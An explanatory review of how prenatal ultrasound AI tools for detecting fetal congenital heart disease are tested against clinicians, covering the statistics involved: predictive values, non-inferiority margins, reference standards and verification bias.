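# Testing prenatal imaging AI against expert clinicians: reader studies, external validation and dataset shift

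## How prenatal scans work and what accuracy figures mean

Prenatal ultrasound uses sound waves to make moving pictures of a fetus. Most countries offer pregnant women one scan in mid-pregnancy, called the anomaly scan, in which a trained operator looks for structural malformations. Research groups and manufacturers have built artificial intelligence (AI) tools that analyse these pictures, and they often report that a tool is at least as accurate as a clinician. Judging these claims requires knowing what clinicians do during the scan, how often they miss something, and what the accuracy figures count. Most of the evidence concerns congenital heart disease (CHD), a structural heart defect present at birth. It affects nearly 0.8% of live births, according to D'Alberti, Patey and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial intelligence-enabled prenatal ultrasound for the detection of fetal cardiac abnormalities*.

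### The scan

England has had a national protocol for the anomaly scan since 2010. Under the National Health Service (NHS) handbook chapter *20-week screening scan*, women can have the scan between 18 weeks and 20 weeks and 6 days of pregnancy, and it screens for 11 conditions. The *20-week screening scan pathway requirements* set aside at least 30 minutes for a single fetus, to cover a talk beforehand, the examination, the results and record-keeping.

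A sonographer, who may have trained as a radiographer, midwife, nurse or doctor, moves a hand-held probe over the woman's abdomen. Each position shows one thin slice through the fetus, and the sonographer slides and tilts the probe until the slice matches a prescribed cross-section, called a standard view. The heart needs five standard views: one to check which side the organs lie on, one through all four chambers, one of each outflow tract (the two channels through which blood leaves the heart), and one of the great vessels beside the windpipe. The sonographer also measures the fetus's head, abdomen and thigh bone, and saves pictures.

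The English programme requires clinics to archive six images, none of which shows the heart. ISUOG (2022), the international society for ultrasound in obstetrics, strongly suggests storing both reports and images. If a clinic kept no picture of the heart, anyone studying errors cannot tell later whether a missed heart defect was out of view or in view and overlooked.

Women hear the findings the same day. If the fetus lies awkwardly, or the mother's weight or fibroids blur the picture, the clinic offers one repeat scan by 23 weeks. If the sonographer suspects a heart defect, the woman goes on to fetal echocardiography, a detailed ultrasound of the heart by a specialist. Under the programme's *Fetal anomaly screening standards valid for data collected from 1 April 2026*, at least 85% of women with a suspected condition should see someone within three working days if the referral is within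 the same hospital organisation, or five if it is elsewhere. If nothing looks wrong, screening ends and the next check is the physical examination of the newborn.

Getting the right view of the fetal heart and reading it are separate skills, and better reading can't make up for a view that was never obtained. Day, Kainz and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence, fetal echocardiography, and congenital heart disease*, describe why getting the view is hard. The heart fills only a small part of the picture and may point in any direction, the fetus keeps moving, and bone casts shadows. Operators also choose their own brightness, depth and magnification, so two operators can produce quite different pictures of the same heart. According to the review, in most missed cases the sonographer either did not obtain the correct view or did not recognise a defect that was clearly visible.

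### How many defects sonographers find

Published detection rates for one country can differ by more than ten percentage points, largely because they are based on different groups of babies. Day, Matthew and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Assist in the Screening Fetal Anomaly Ultrasound Scan (PROMETHEUS)*, cite a detection rate of 50.4% for UK infants who needed heart surgery. The national audit body NICOR (2022) reported 52% for infants who needed a procedure in their first year. Its 2025 report still gave 52% and called it a plateau, as quoted in *Update 52; NICOR Annual CHD Report 2025* (2025) by Molly's Missing Views, a campaign for standardised heart scans.

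Huang, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found in *Congenital heart disease in England* that 63.7% of cases were detected before birth. They linked national registers to trace 11,265 cases with birth or due dates from 2018 to 2020, including babies who never had a procedure and pregnancies that ended in termination. They counted every terminated pregnancy as detected before birth, which is reasonable but raises the rate. Without those 1,766 pregnancies, the rate is about 57%.

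Aldridge, Pandya and colleagues (2022), in *Detection rates of a national fetal anomaly screening programme*, asked the narrower question of how often the anomaly scan found any of 14 listed conditions that had not been diagnosed earlier. Of the 6,009 diagnoses they counted, the scan picked up 4,958 and missed 915. In another 80 the scan was still inconclusive after two attempts, and in 56 the woman never had a complete scan. The table compares their results for four heart defects with the registry figures and the lowest rate that the English standards accept. The standards set no rate for the last two defects.

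| Heart defect | Found at any time before birth (Huang and colleagues) | Found at the scan itself (Aldridge and colleagues) | Lowest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypoplastic left heart syndrome (left side underdeveloped) | 94.2% | 92.7% | 80% |
| Transposition of the great arteries (the two main arteries swapped) | 86.1% | 84.9% | 70% |
| Atrioventricular septal defect (hole at the centre of the heart) | 81.4% | 69.2% | 50% |
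| Tetralogy of Fallot (four linked defects) | 78.1% | 75.4% | 55% |
| Isolated ventricular septal defect (hole between the lower chambers) | 44.6% | – | – |
| Totally anomalous pulmonary venous connection (lung veins joined to the wrong place) | 18.9% | – | – |

Detection rates vary far more by type of defect than by region. Huang and colleagues found that rates ranged from 53.8% to 69.0% across English regions. The regional spread is similar in the United States, where HealthDay (2025) reports a study of 108,512 infants who had heart surgery. Detection in that study ranged from 43.6% to 56.2% by region but from 13.1% to 77.1% by defect, and it rose over the years for defects that show up on the outflow views but not on the four-chamber view. Worldwide, the review *Complex Screening for Congenital Cardiovascular Malformations* gives a range of 13% to 92% for critical CHD, the kind that needs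 treatment soon after birth.

Detection rates for other malformations vary about as much. Cochrane's *Accuracy of a first- and second-trimester ultrasound scan for identifying fetal anomalies*, a 2024 review of 87 studies, estimates that a single mid-pregnancy scan finds 50.5% of all structural anomalies. The rate ranges from 33.3% for the digestive tract to 90.8% for the abdominal wall. The review rates the certainty of the overall figure as very low. Many of the anomalies that are easier to detect had probably been found before women entered the studies, which would make the scan look worse than it is.

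Few of these misses happen because women skip the scan. According to the *Antenatal and newborn screening KPI data*, 98.9% of eligible women in England completed it in the last quarter of 2024. So most of the room for improvement is in the scan itself.

Finding a heart defect before birth lets parents and doctors plan delivery at a hospital with heart specialists. For critical defects, D'Alberti and colleagues cite death rates before surgery of 0.3% in babies diagnosed before birth and 3.0% in those diagnosed after. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Echocardiography* reports that the benefit is clearest for critical defects and transposition of the great arteries, and less consistent for other congenital heart defects.

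### Four kinds of AI tool

AI tools for the anomaly scan do one or more of four jobs, and the word "accuracy" means something different for each.

View-finding tools recognise standard views during a live scan. SonoNet, which Day and colleagues helped to develop, is a neural network trained on labelled scans from 2,694 volunteers. It sorts video frames as they arrive, so the machine can save the right one without the sonographer freezing the picture. Its accuracy is the share of views it labels correctly, and the sonographer still makes every diagnosis. The tool in the PROMETHEUS trial works the same way and also takes measurements.

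Measurement tools place the callipers and report the size of the head, abdomen or thigh bone. The relevant accuracy figure is their error in millimetres.

Quality-control tools grade existing images. The 2021 review describes one that picks out four-chamber views and scores them for brightness, magnification and whether the expected landmarks are visible. A low score can prompt the sonographer to try again during the same appointment, so these tools might help prevent misses caused by poor views.

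Tools that flag abnormal findings come closest to diagnosis. The best-known early example for the heart, by Arnaout and colleagues, used more than 107,000 images from 1,326 scans. One network picked out the standard views and another separated normal hearts from those with complex congenital heart disease. The system reached a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 96% and an area under the curve of 0.99. Day and colleagues called this performance comparable to that of expert clinicians.

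### The same figures in 10,000 scans

Suppose a clinic scans 10,000 fetuses, of which 1% have CHD, a round figure close to the true rate. Suppose also that its flagging tool has the 95% and 96% just quoted, and that both figures hold up in ordinary use, which is a generous assumption.

| | CHD | No CHD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the fetus | 95 | 396 | 491 |
| Tool does not flag the fetus | 5 | 9,504 | 9,509 |
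| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of affected fetuses that the tool flags, 95 of 100. Specificity is the share of unaffected fetuses that it does not flag, 9,504 of 9,900. When the tool flags a baby, the woman wants to know how likely the baby is to have a heart defect. That probability is the positive predictive value, 95 of 491, or 19%. About four in five flags are therefore false alarms, even though the tool has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 96%. Only 5 of the 9,509 unflagged fetuses have a heart defect.

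The low value comes from prevalence, the share of fetuses who have the condition. Affected fetuses are so rare that a 4% error rate among the healthy ones swamps them. In general

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

Severe CHD occurs in about 3 of every 1,000 live births, according to *Diagnostic Performance of Standardized First Trimester Fetal Echocardiography*. If only alarms for severe defects count as correct, the predictive value drops to about 7%. In the 1,326 scans that Arnaout's group used, 400 fetuses had CHD. At that prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a predictive value of 91%. A predictive value from a research collection therefore does not apply directly to a clinic.

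A flagging tool usually gives each fetus a score, and its makers choose a threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more affected fetuses but also flags more healthy ones. Suppose the clinic raises it until only 1% of healthy fetuses set off the alarm, and sensitivity falls to 80% (a figure invented for illustration). The tool would then give 80 true alarms and 99 false ones, a predictive value of 45%, and would miss 20 defects instead of 5.

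The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off at every possible threshold, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) on the horizontal. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen affected fetus scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool gives 1. The AUC does not depend on prevalence, so it is convenient for comparing tools but rather poor at predicting what a clinic will see. It also includes thresholds that no screening programme would choose, such as those that flag a third of all healthy fetuses. Only the narrow strip at the far left of the curve, where false alarms are rare, is useful for screening.

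Current screening shows how narrow that strip is. Cochrane estimates that a single mid-pregnancy scan gives a false-positive diagnosis to 205 of 98,224 healthy fetuses, or about 0.2%. In the clinic above, that would be some 21 false alarms, against the tool's 396. The comparison is rough, because the estimate covers all anomalies and many of the studies behind it did not check every normal result after birth, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap. D'Alberti and colleagues pooled studies of AI for fetal hearts and found an average sensitivity of 89% and specificity of 91%, which in the same clinic would mean 891 false alarms and a predictive value of 9%.

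Nobody can properly calculate the specificity or predictive value of prenatal scans in England, because there is no national figure for how often sonographers raise a false alarm. Aldridge and colleagues collected results only for babies with a confirmed diagnosis, so their audit includes no false positives. England does have good figures for what its sonographers miss.

### What a false alarm and a miss cost

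A woman who gets a false alarm has a worrying conversation on the day of the scan and then waits several days. Specialist ultrasound often settles the question, but some women are also offered an invasive genetic test. False alarms also take up specialists' time, which is already scarce. England scanned 134,904 women in the last quarter of 2024. If a tool with 96% specificity had screened them all, and every flag had led to a referral, fetal heart clinics would have seen roughly 5,300 healthy fetuses.

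The sonographer can look again and overrule the tool, so not every flag has to lead to a referral. But a sonographer who has learned that four in five flags are false may also dismiss the correct ones.

Missed defects affect fewer families than false alarms do, but the harm to each family is greater. Many babies with critical congenital heart disease (CHD) look well at first because a fetal blood vessel, the ductus arteriosus, stays open for a while after birth and maintains their circulation. The review *Pulse Oximetry Screening in the Newborn* reports that physical examination before discharge misses up to half of critical defects, and that about 40% of the babies it misses return to hospital in cardiogenic shock, when the heart can no longer pump enough blood. When a prenatal scan misses the defect, the parents also lose the chance to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Of the 556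 pregnancies with hypoplastic left heart syndrome that Huang and colleagues traced, 284 ended in termination.

At England's detection rate of 63.7%, clinicians find about 64 of the clinic's 100 affected fetuses. By rough calculation, the tool would find about 31 more and raise some 375 extra false alarms, or 12 for each additional defect found. Whether the extra detections justify the false alarms depends on which defects they are. Isolated ventricular septal defects make up about 40% of all the CHD that England misses before birth, and two thirds of the fetuses with one are born alive and need no procedure in their first year. Totally anomalous pulmonary venous connection is much rarer, but sonographers miss four cases in five, and 130 of the 148 affected babies needed a procedure in infancy. A tool could therefore raise its sensitivity for CHD substantially by finding small ventricular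 septal defects, while doing very little for the babies who are in danger.

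## Stating the claim and choosing whom to compare with

A tool can match experts on one group of heart defects and do much worse than them on another. A claim that it is "as good as experts" therefore means little unless its makers specify the task, including which defects it covers. They also need to state which images the tool and the clinicians had, where the scans came from, who the clinicians were, and how much worse the tool could have performed and still counted as equal.

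A 2021 press release from the University of California, San Francisco, *Fetal Heart Defect Detection Improved by Using Machine Learning*, says that humans detect as few as 30% to 50% of complex CHD worldwide, and then that a model detected 95% in its test set. The two figures describe different fetuses, so they don't show that the model doubles detection, though most readers would conclude that it does. The worldwide figure covers all affected pregnancies, including those in which the sonographer never got a usable view. The 95% comes from *An ensemble of neural networks provides expert-level prenatal detection* (Arnaout, Curran and colleagues, 2021), which tested the model on 37 affected fetuses from one university hospital. All of them had also had a specialist echocardiogram, so a fetus with a defect that no one had suspected was unlikely to be included.

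A complete claim would be longer, but someone could check it. One example is that the tool, using the images that sonographers in ordinary clinics save at 18 to 22 weeks, finds at least as many defects needing treatment in the first year as the same sonographers found on the live scan, within a margin of three percentage points, and raises at most one extra false alarm per 100 healthy fetuses.

### Three claims that need different designs

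The *standalone* claim is that the AI, working by itself, is at least as accurate as clinicians. To test it, researchers compare the AI's and the clinicians' assessments of the same fetuses with a record of which ones were affected. They can take the clinicians' assessments from the sonographers' original reports, which reflect real care. Or they can ask a panel to read the saved images, which gives the panel the same material as the AI but differs from how screening is done in practice. In *Deep-learning model for prenatal congenital heart disease screening generalizes to community setting*, a Dutch test of the UCSF model, Athalye, van Nisselrooij and colleagues (2024) used both methods and found sensitivities of 53% for the live scans, 55% for the panel and 91% for the model.

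A good standalone result shows that the saved images contain enough information to spot the defect. It doesn't measure how many more defects a clinic would find by using the tool, because a sonographer would still be doing the scan and could overrule the tool.

The *assistance* claim is that clinicians do better with the AI than without it. Each clinician serves as their own comparison, reading the same cases with and without the AI's output, in random order. AuntMinnie's *AI assistance improves CHD detection on prenatal ultrasound* describes one such study, in which 14 obstetricians and specialists in high-risk pregnancy had an AUC of 0.83 unaided and 0.97 with the AI. A tool that beats clinicians on its own may still fail to improve their work if they dismiss its correct flags or accept its wrong ones. Most radiology studies test the algorithm by itself, according to *Human–AI interaction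 and collaboration in radiology* (2026).

The strongest claim is *rule-out*, which means that the AI can identify scans so clearly normal that no clinician needs to review them. In many American practices a sonographer takes the images and a doctor reads them afterwards, so a rule-out tool could save the doctor's time. In England the sonographer reads the heart while scanning, so there is no separate review to drop.

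To test a rule-out tool, researchers have to compare a pathway in which clinicians review every scan with one in which they skip the scans the tool clears. They also have to follow up the babies whose scans were cleared, because a missed defect would not lead to further tests. D'Alberti and colleagues describe no such study in their review of AI for fetal hearts.

Makers of such tools like to quote the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged fetuses who are healthy. Arnaout's group reported 100%, but the model had missed two of the 37 affected fetuses, and the figure rounds to 100% only because healthy fetuses are so numerous. Clearing all 4,108 scans in that test without looking at them would have given 99.1%. For a rule-out tool, the lower end of the uncertainty range for sensitivity is more useful. Here it was 84%, meaning the model could miss as many as 16 in every 100 affected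 fetuses.

### Superiority and non-inferiority

"Better than clinicians" and "no worse than clinicians" are different hypotheses. To test either one, researchers subtract the clinicians' sensitivity from the tool's and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference. If they repeated the study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference.

The tool is *superior* if the whole interval lies above zero. It is *non-inferior* if the whole interval lies above −M, where M is the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss the researchers agreed in advance to tolerate. A finding of "no statistically significant difference" does not by itself show either. With few cases the interval is wide, so even a large gap between tool and clinicians may not be statistically significant.

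The choice of margin can decide the result. Suppose a tool and a group of clinicians each judge the same 400 affected hearts.

| | Tool finds the defect | Tool misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians find the defect | 286 | 54 | 340 |
| Clinicians miss it | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 316 | 84 | 400 |

The clinicians' sensitivity is 85% and the tool's is 79%, a difference of −6 percentage points. Only the hearts on which the two disagree, 54 and 30 of them, tell the tool and the clinicians apart, and the standard error of the difference is

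√(54 + 30 − (54 − 30)² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 = 0.0227, or about 2.3 points.

The 95% confidence interval is −6 ± 1.96 standard errors, or −10.5 to −1.5. The tool fails the non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 or 10 points. With a margin of 15 points it passes, and its makers can advertise it as non-inferior to clinicians, even though it is worse than them, since the whole interval lies below zero. In the clinic from the previous section, where 100 of 10,000 fetuses have CHD, it would miss about six more defects than the clinicians do, and possibly ten.

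A margin should be based on a judgement about harm, made with people who understand how a missed defect affects a family. In practice, researchers are strongly tempted to choose wide margins, because halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of cases a study needs, and affected fetuses are scarce.

Sensitivity and specificity each need a margin, because a tool that flagged every fetus would be superior on sensitivity but useless. Equal losses on the two measures also have very different effects. In the clinic of 10,000, losing five points of sensitivity means 5 more missed defects, while losing five points of specificity means 495 more false alarms.

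Another weakness of non-inferiority is that a poor comparison makes it easier to prove. If the images are so bad that neither the tool nor the clinicians can read them, the difference in their performance shrinks towards zero and the tool passes. If the clinicians have less information than they would at work, the tool only has to keep up with people working at a disadvantage.

### What "expert-level" meant in 2021

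The study by Arnaout's group has "expert-level" in its title. Its 1,326 training examinations were 787 specialist echocardiograms of normal hearts, 400 echocardiograms of abnormal hearts and 139 ordinary screening scans. The researchers left out isolated ventricular septal defects because these rarely need treatment around birth. This made the task easier than finding all CHD, but more relevant to the baby's care.

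For the main test they took the screening scans of 125 fetuses, 37 of them with CHD, and added 3,983 normal scans to lower the proportion affected to 0.9%, about the same as in the population. The AUC of 0.99, the sensitivity of 95% (confidence interval 84–99%) and the specificity of 96% (95–97%) quoted earlier come from these 4,108 scans. The researchers calculated the AUC using only images that the view-finding network had labelled with confidence above a cut-off. They chose the cut-off using echocardiograms of the same 125 fetuses, who supplied every affected case in the test. Because the cut-off applies to views and not diagnoses, this probably inflated the result only slightly, but a stricter design would have set it using other patients.

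The figures also depend heavily on the images. When the researchers used only views that the model had accepted but their experts had not rated as good enough for diagnosis, sensitivity stayed at 95% but specificity fell to 39%. In the clinic of 10,000, that would mean about 6,000 false alarms. On echocardiograms from a hospital in Boston, the AUC was 0.89.

None of these results compares the model with clinicians reading the same scans. The researchers made that comparison in a much smaller test with seven clinicians: senior doctors in fetal cardiology and high-risk pregnancy, experienced heart sonographers, and fellows, who are doctors still in specialist training. The clinicians and the model each got five still images per heart, one for each standard view, and had to say whether the heart was normal. Only 38 of the 125 scans contained all five views.

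| | Model | Seven clinicians, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 88% (47–100%) | 86% (82–90%) |
| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 90% (73–98%) | 68% (64–72%) |

The model's percentages and intervals are consistent with it classifying 7 of 8 affected hearts and 27 of 30 normal ones correctly. If it had missed one more affected heart, its sensitivity would have been 75%. The clinicians' narrow interval doesn't help much, because seven people reading the same eight affected hearts still provide evidence about only those eight.

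Arnaout and colleagues called the model's sensitivity "comparable" to the clinicians' because the difference was not significant (P = 0.3). They stated no non-inferiority margin. The lower end of the model's confidence interval is 39 percentage points below the clinicians' average, so by a rough estimate the model would have passed a non-inferiority test only with a margin of about 40 points, which is far too wide for a screening test.

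The model's specificity was significantly better than the clinicians' (P = 0.04), but the clinicians' specificity was unusually low. They called almost a third of the healthy hearts abnormal, whereas in ordinary screening about 0.2% of healthy fetuses get a false diagnosis of any kind, according to the Cochrane estimate in the previous section. The clinicians were not doing their usual job, since they had five still images instead of a moving heart and knew they were being tested.

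The design is defensible, because the researchers wanted a task that people could finish and wanted to imitate a clinic that saves only the minimum set of views. They also called for prospective testing on consecutive patients in several centres, including ones without special expertise. But the reference answers for both the model and the specialists came from clinicians who had the whole examination, so the study could not have shown that the model equals an expert who scans the fetus. "Expert-level" meant that the model and seven specialists, each looking at five still pictures, recognised a similar share of eight abnormal hearts.

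### The comparisons since then

D'Alberti and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2025 and found 15 studies, covering 30,121 fetuses. In 14 of them, the researchers tested a model they had built themselves. Pooling the results gave the 89% sensitivity (confidence interval 83–93%) and 91% specificity (84–95%) quoted earlier. Models built to spot one particular defect were more sensitive (92%) than models for CHD in general (85%), with about the same specificity.

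Eleven of the studies compared the AI with clinicians. Overall, the AI did better than less experienced operators and slightly worse than experts in fetal cardiology, but the evidence for this ranking is weak.

The groups of clinicians were small, with a median of six people. They were usually not blinded, so they knew what the researchers were testing and expected far more heart defects than they would see at work. Congenital heart disease made up 0.9% to 60% of cases, depending on the study. Readers who expect disease tend to call more hearts abnormal, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The comparison therefore probably makes the AI look better on false alarms and may make it look worse on missed defects. However, clinicians reading saved images cannot move the probe, which lowers their sensitivity. The published figures are not enough to work out the net effect.

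The studies also defined "less experienced" and "expert" loosely. "Less experienced" mostly meant fellows, residents, trainees and junior sonographers, and a tool that beats a trainee on still images may not beat a sonographer who does anomaly scans every working day. For experts, some researchers required more than 10 years of practice and others 15 to 25, while others went by caseload, training courses or job title. Only one of the 11 studies compared the AI with the results of a real screening programme, and only two of all 15 took their scans from community screening clinics, where most of the misses happen.

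No single study has much effect on the review's averages. Leaving out any one of them kept the pooled sensitivity between 87% and 90%, and leaving out the three with the highest risk of bias raised it to 92% and the specificity to 94%. But nearly all the studies tested models on stored images from specialist hospitals, and leaving out three can't remove a bias that the rest share. Where a team reported several models, D'Alberti and colleagues also took the one with the highest specificity, which suits a screening programme but tends to raise the pooled specificity.

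None of the 15 studies was a randomised trial or a prospective study of how well the tools work in diagnosis. The review rates the certainty of its evidence as low, which in its grading system means that the true accuracy may differ substantially from the estimate.

### What to write down before the study starts

D'Alberti and colleagues also scored how completely each study described its methods, and the median score was 53% of the checklist items. This is a little harsh, because the researchers submitted all their papers before the checklist came out in April 2024.

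Which checklist applies depends on the kind of study. The one in the review, TRIPOD+AI, is for studies that build or test prediction models (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024, *TRIPOD+AI statement*). STARD-AI is for studies of how accurately a finished tool diagnoses a condition, which include most standalone comparisons. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adds or changes 18 items in an older checklist for diagnostic tests, such as those on the dataset, the evaluation of the AI, and bias between groups of patients.

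DECIDE-AI is for the stage when clinicians first use a tool on a small number of real patients. Its statement, *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022), emphasises safety and how people work with the tool. For randomised trials, CONSORT-AI, set out by Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020), covers the trial report, and its companion, SPIRIT-AI, covers the protocol. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, CONSORT-AI has 14 extra items and SPIRIT-AI has 15, including the algorithm's version, the handling of its input and an analysis of its errors.

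A team can report everything these checklists require and still make an unfair comparison, so reviewers judge fairness with other tools. One is QUADAS-C, which covers comparisons between a model and clinicians, or between assisted and unassisted reading. According to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, its questions include whether both tests were given to the same patients or to randomly allocated patients, and whether those interpreting one test were blind to the results of the other.

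A good protocol settles the following before anyone sees a result:

- which of the three claims the study tests, who will use the tool, and how skilled they need to be
- which defects count, and how the researchers will establish that a fetus had one
- which images the tool and the clinicians each get, and how to count a scan that either cannot read
- the version of the software and the threshold above which its score counts as an alarm
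- how many clinicians take part, from what kind of clinic, and with what experience
- the margins for sensitivity and specificity, with a clinical reason for each
- the number of affected and unaffected fetuses, and the calculation behind it

The threshold and the margins matter most, because they are the easiest to adjust afterwards. In the example of the 400 hearts, a team that already knew its interval ended at −10.5 could choose a margin of 11 points, justify it in writing, and pass. The main protection against this is registering the protocol publicly before the study starts. STARD-AI has items for the registration number and the protocol's location, but these are easy to leave empty. One research team's filled-in copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has page references for most of the items, but the entries for the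 planned sample size, the registration and the protocol are blank.

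## Establishing whether the fetus was really affected

To count a tool's hits and misses, researchers first need to know which fetuses had a heart defect. The method they use to find out is called the reference standard. Nobody can inspect a fetal heart directly at 20 weeks, so reference standards in prenatal AI research range from a surgeon's findings in the operating theatre to three experts' opinions of the same image the AI analysed. A weak standard can make a tool look much better or much worse than it is.

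### The possible standards, strongest first

The best evidence comes after birth, from surgery or from imaging of the newborn. In *Integrated prenatal and postnatal management for neonates with transposition of the great arteries*, doctors compared scans of 134 babies with the findings at surgery, or with later imaging if the baby had no operation. The prenatal scans had the main diagnosis right in 99.3% of cases. When the doctors also counted details such as a hole between the ventricles or a break in the aortic arch, prenatal ultrasound was right in 60.4% of cases and postnatal ultrasound in 88.8%. A study can therefore accept weaker evidence if the AI only has to judge whether a heart is normal than if it has to name the defect.

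Follow-up after birth is slow because a short one can miss serious defects. Coarctation, a narrowing of the aorta, can kill a baby if untreated, yet pulse oximetry, which measures oxygen through the skin, misses up to 80% of cases before the baby goes home, according to *Fetal aortic coarctation*. A year of follow-up should catch most defects that need early treatment. Finding the small ones too would require an echocardiogram for every baby, which is a lot of scanning when more than 99 in 100 are healthy.

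If the pregnancy ends in termination or fetal death, a post-mortem can be used to check the prenatal diagnosis. The review *Fetal pathology meets clinical genetics* cites studies in which autopsy added information in 22% to 62% of cases and changed the diagnosis in 1% to 33%. In one fetus, autopsy showed that what looked like small, bright kidneys on ultrasound were enlarged adrenal glands, and that the kidneys were absent.

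A post-mortem that disagrees with the prenatal scan does not always mean the sonographer was wrong, because tissue breaks down after death and some signs disappear. In *Diagnostic value of virtual autopsy using pm-MRI at 3T*, pathologists could not confirm that a brain structure was missing in one fetus because the brain had decomposed too far. *Postmortem microfocus computed tomography for noninvasive autopsies* compared prenatal ultrasound with detailed CT after death in 266 fetuses. Nine had an abnormality on ultrasound but a normal CT. Four of the nine had shown hydrops, a build-up of fluid, which was no longer evident.

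Birth-defect registries collect diagnoses from many hospitals and can include babies whom the original clinic never saw again. Once a registry exists, each extra case costs little. But registries miss defects that nobody diagnosed or reported, and they often don't record false alarms, as in the English audit by Aldridge's team.

Fetal echocardiography gives an answer before birth and is reliable for major defects. In *Clinical utility of fetal echocardiography*, an Egyptian study that checked 57 newborns, it identified all the complex defects but missed one coarctation and two tiny holes between the ventricles. In *Comparison of the Results of Prenatal and Postnatal Echocardiography*, Mamalis, Koehler and colleagues (2023) found almost perfect agreement in 242 cases. However, they included only children with a heart diagnosis both before and after birth, so their comparison leaves out every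 complete miss and every false alarm.

Specialists struggle most with coarctation. In *Accurate prenatal diagnosis of coarctation of the aorta by 3-step echocardiographic diagnostic protocol*, 47 of 154 fetuses with suspected coarctation had it after birth, and the other 107 had normal arches. The proportion was similar in *Hemodynamic and developmental biomarkers enhance prenatal coarctation prediction*, at 28 of 83. A study that treated prenatal suspicion as the truth would have wrongly labelled about two babies as affected for every baby who had coarctation.

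The clinical report, which is what the sonographer or doctor wrote at the time, exists for every scan and costs almost nothing to use as the reference standard. But if they missed a heart defect, the report describes the heart as normal, and an AI that correctly flags the defect is counted as giving a false positive. This standard also cannot show that an AI is more accurate than the clinicians, because it treats their findings as correct.

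The easiest standard to organise is a vote by experts on the stored images. It suits questions about what is visible in a picture but is weak evidence of whether the fetus was affected. Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026), in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, tested software from the French company Sonio this way. Three experts judged each image without seeing the eventual diagnosis or the rest of the examination, so an image from a fetus with a severe defect could count as normal if that view looked normal. Some images came from cases with a "confirmed diagnosis", but this meant a diagnosis in the ultrasound report, with no check after birth.

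A panel can do better if it sees the whole examination. Zelop, Lam-Rachlin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for the Detection of Fetal Ultrasound Findings*, studied BrightHeart's software, which looks for eight suspicious findings. Their panel saw at least one of these in 278 of 280 examinations with known severe CHD, so the findings are relevant. It also saw at least one in each of 33 examinations without known severe CHD. The AI's sensitivity was 98.7% against the panel and 96.8% against known severe disease. Part of the gap comes from four inconclusive examinations that count as misses only in the second figure. Clinicians already knew about all 280 defects, so the study does not show how often such a panel would spot a defect that everyone had missed.

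### When researchers check only the flagged fetuses

Suppose 100 fetuses have a heart defect. The AI flags 60 of them, sonographers find 20 others, and the remaining 20 are born undiagnosed. If researchers follow up only the fetuses that the AI or a sonographer flagged, they know of 80 affected fetuses and report a sensitivity of 60 out of 80, or 75%, when the true figure is 60%. If they follow up only the fetuses that the AI flagged, they find no missed cases and could report 100%.

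This is partial verification, in which some patients get the reference standard and others don't, and the test result influences who does. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that it raises the apparent sensitivity and lowers the apparent specificity. The effect on specificity depends on what researchers do with the fetuses they never checked. In the clinic of 10,000, suppose the AI flags 396 healthy fetuses and sonographers flag 20 others. If researchers exclude the unchecked fetuses, 416 healthy ones remain, of which the AI cleared only 20, giving a specificity of 5%, which is obviously wrong. If they count every unchecked fetus as healthy, the specificity is 96%, which is about right, but the sensitivity is still too high at 75%, and neither figure looks wrong.

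*Incidence, distribution, disease spectrum, and genetic deficits of congenital heart defects in China* describes a screening study in which ultrasound identified heart defects in 18,171 fetuses among 2.45 million pregnancies. Researchers checked 20% of these fetuses by examining the baby or by autopsy. They found the ultrasound diagnosis correct in 88%, but in only 45% of the 44 cases of narrowed or interrupted aortic arch. Because they checked only fetuses with a prenatal diagnosis, the 88% is closer to a predictive value than to a sensitivity.

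*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* counts 51 correction methods. One of the earliest, by Begg and Greenes, applies the disease rate among unflagged patients who were checked to those who were not. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that this method assumes the test result was the only reason for checking anyone. That assumption fails in prenatal care, where women with an unremarkable scan go for fetal echocardiography because of diabetes or a family history. Their fetuses are at higher risk than other unflagged ones, so the correction would overestimate the misses.

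Checking a random sample of unflagged fetuses avoids this problem, but the sample must be large. In the example, the AI leaves 9,544 fetuses unflagged, 40 of them affected. A 10% sample would contain about four of the 40, and multiplying by ten gives the right number on average. But more than one time in five, the sample would contain two or fewer, and the estimated sensitivity would be 75% or higher. The simulations in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* support this.

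Many studies check every fetus but use different methods, sending flagged fetuses to a heart specialist and giving the rest the ordinary newborn examination. This is called differential verification. If the newborn examination catches half of the 20 defects that nobody had noticed, researchers count 90 affected fetuses instead of 100 and report a sensitivity of 67%. That is closer to the true 60% than the 75% they would report if they missed all 20, but it is still too high.

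### When the AI influences the reference standard

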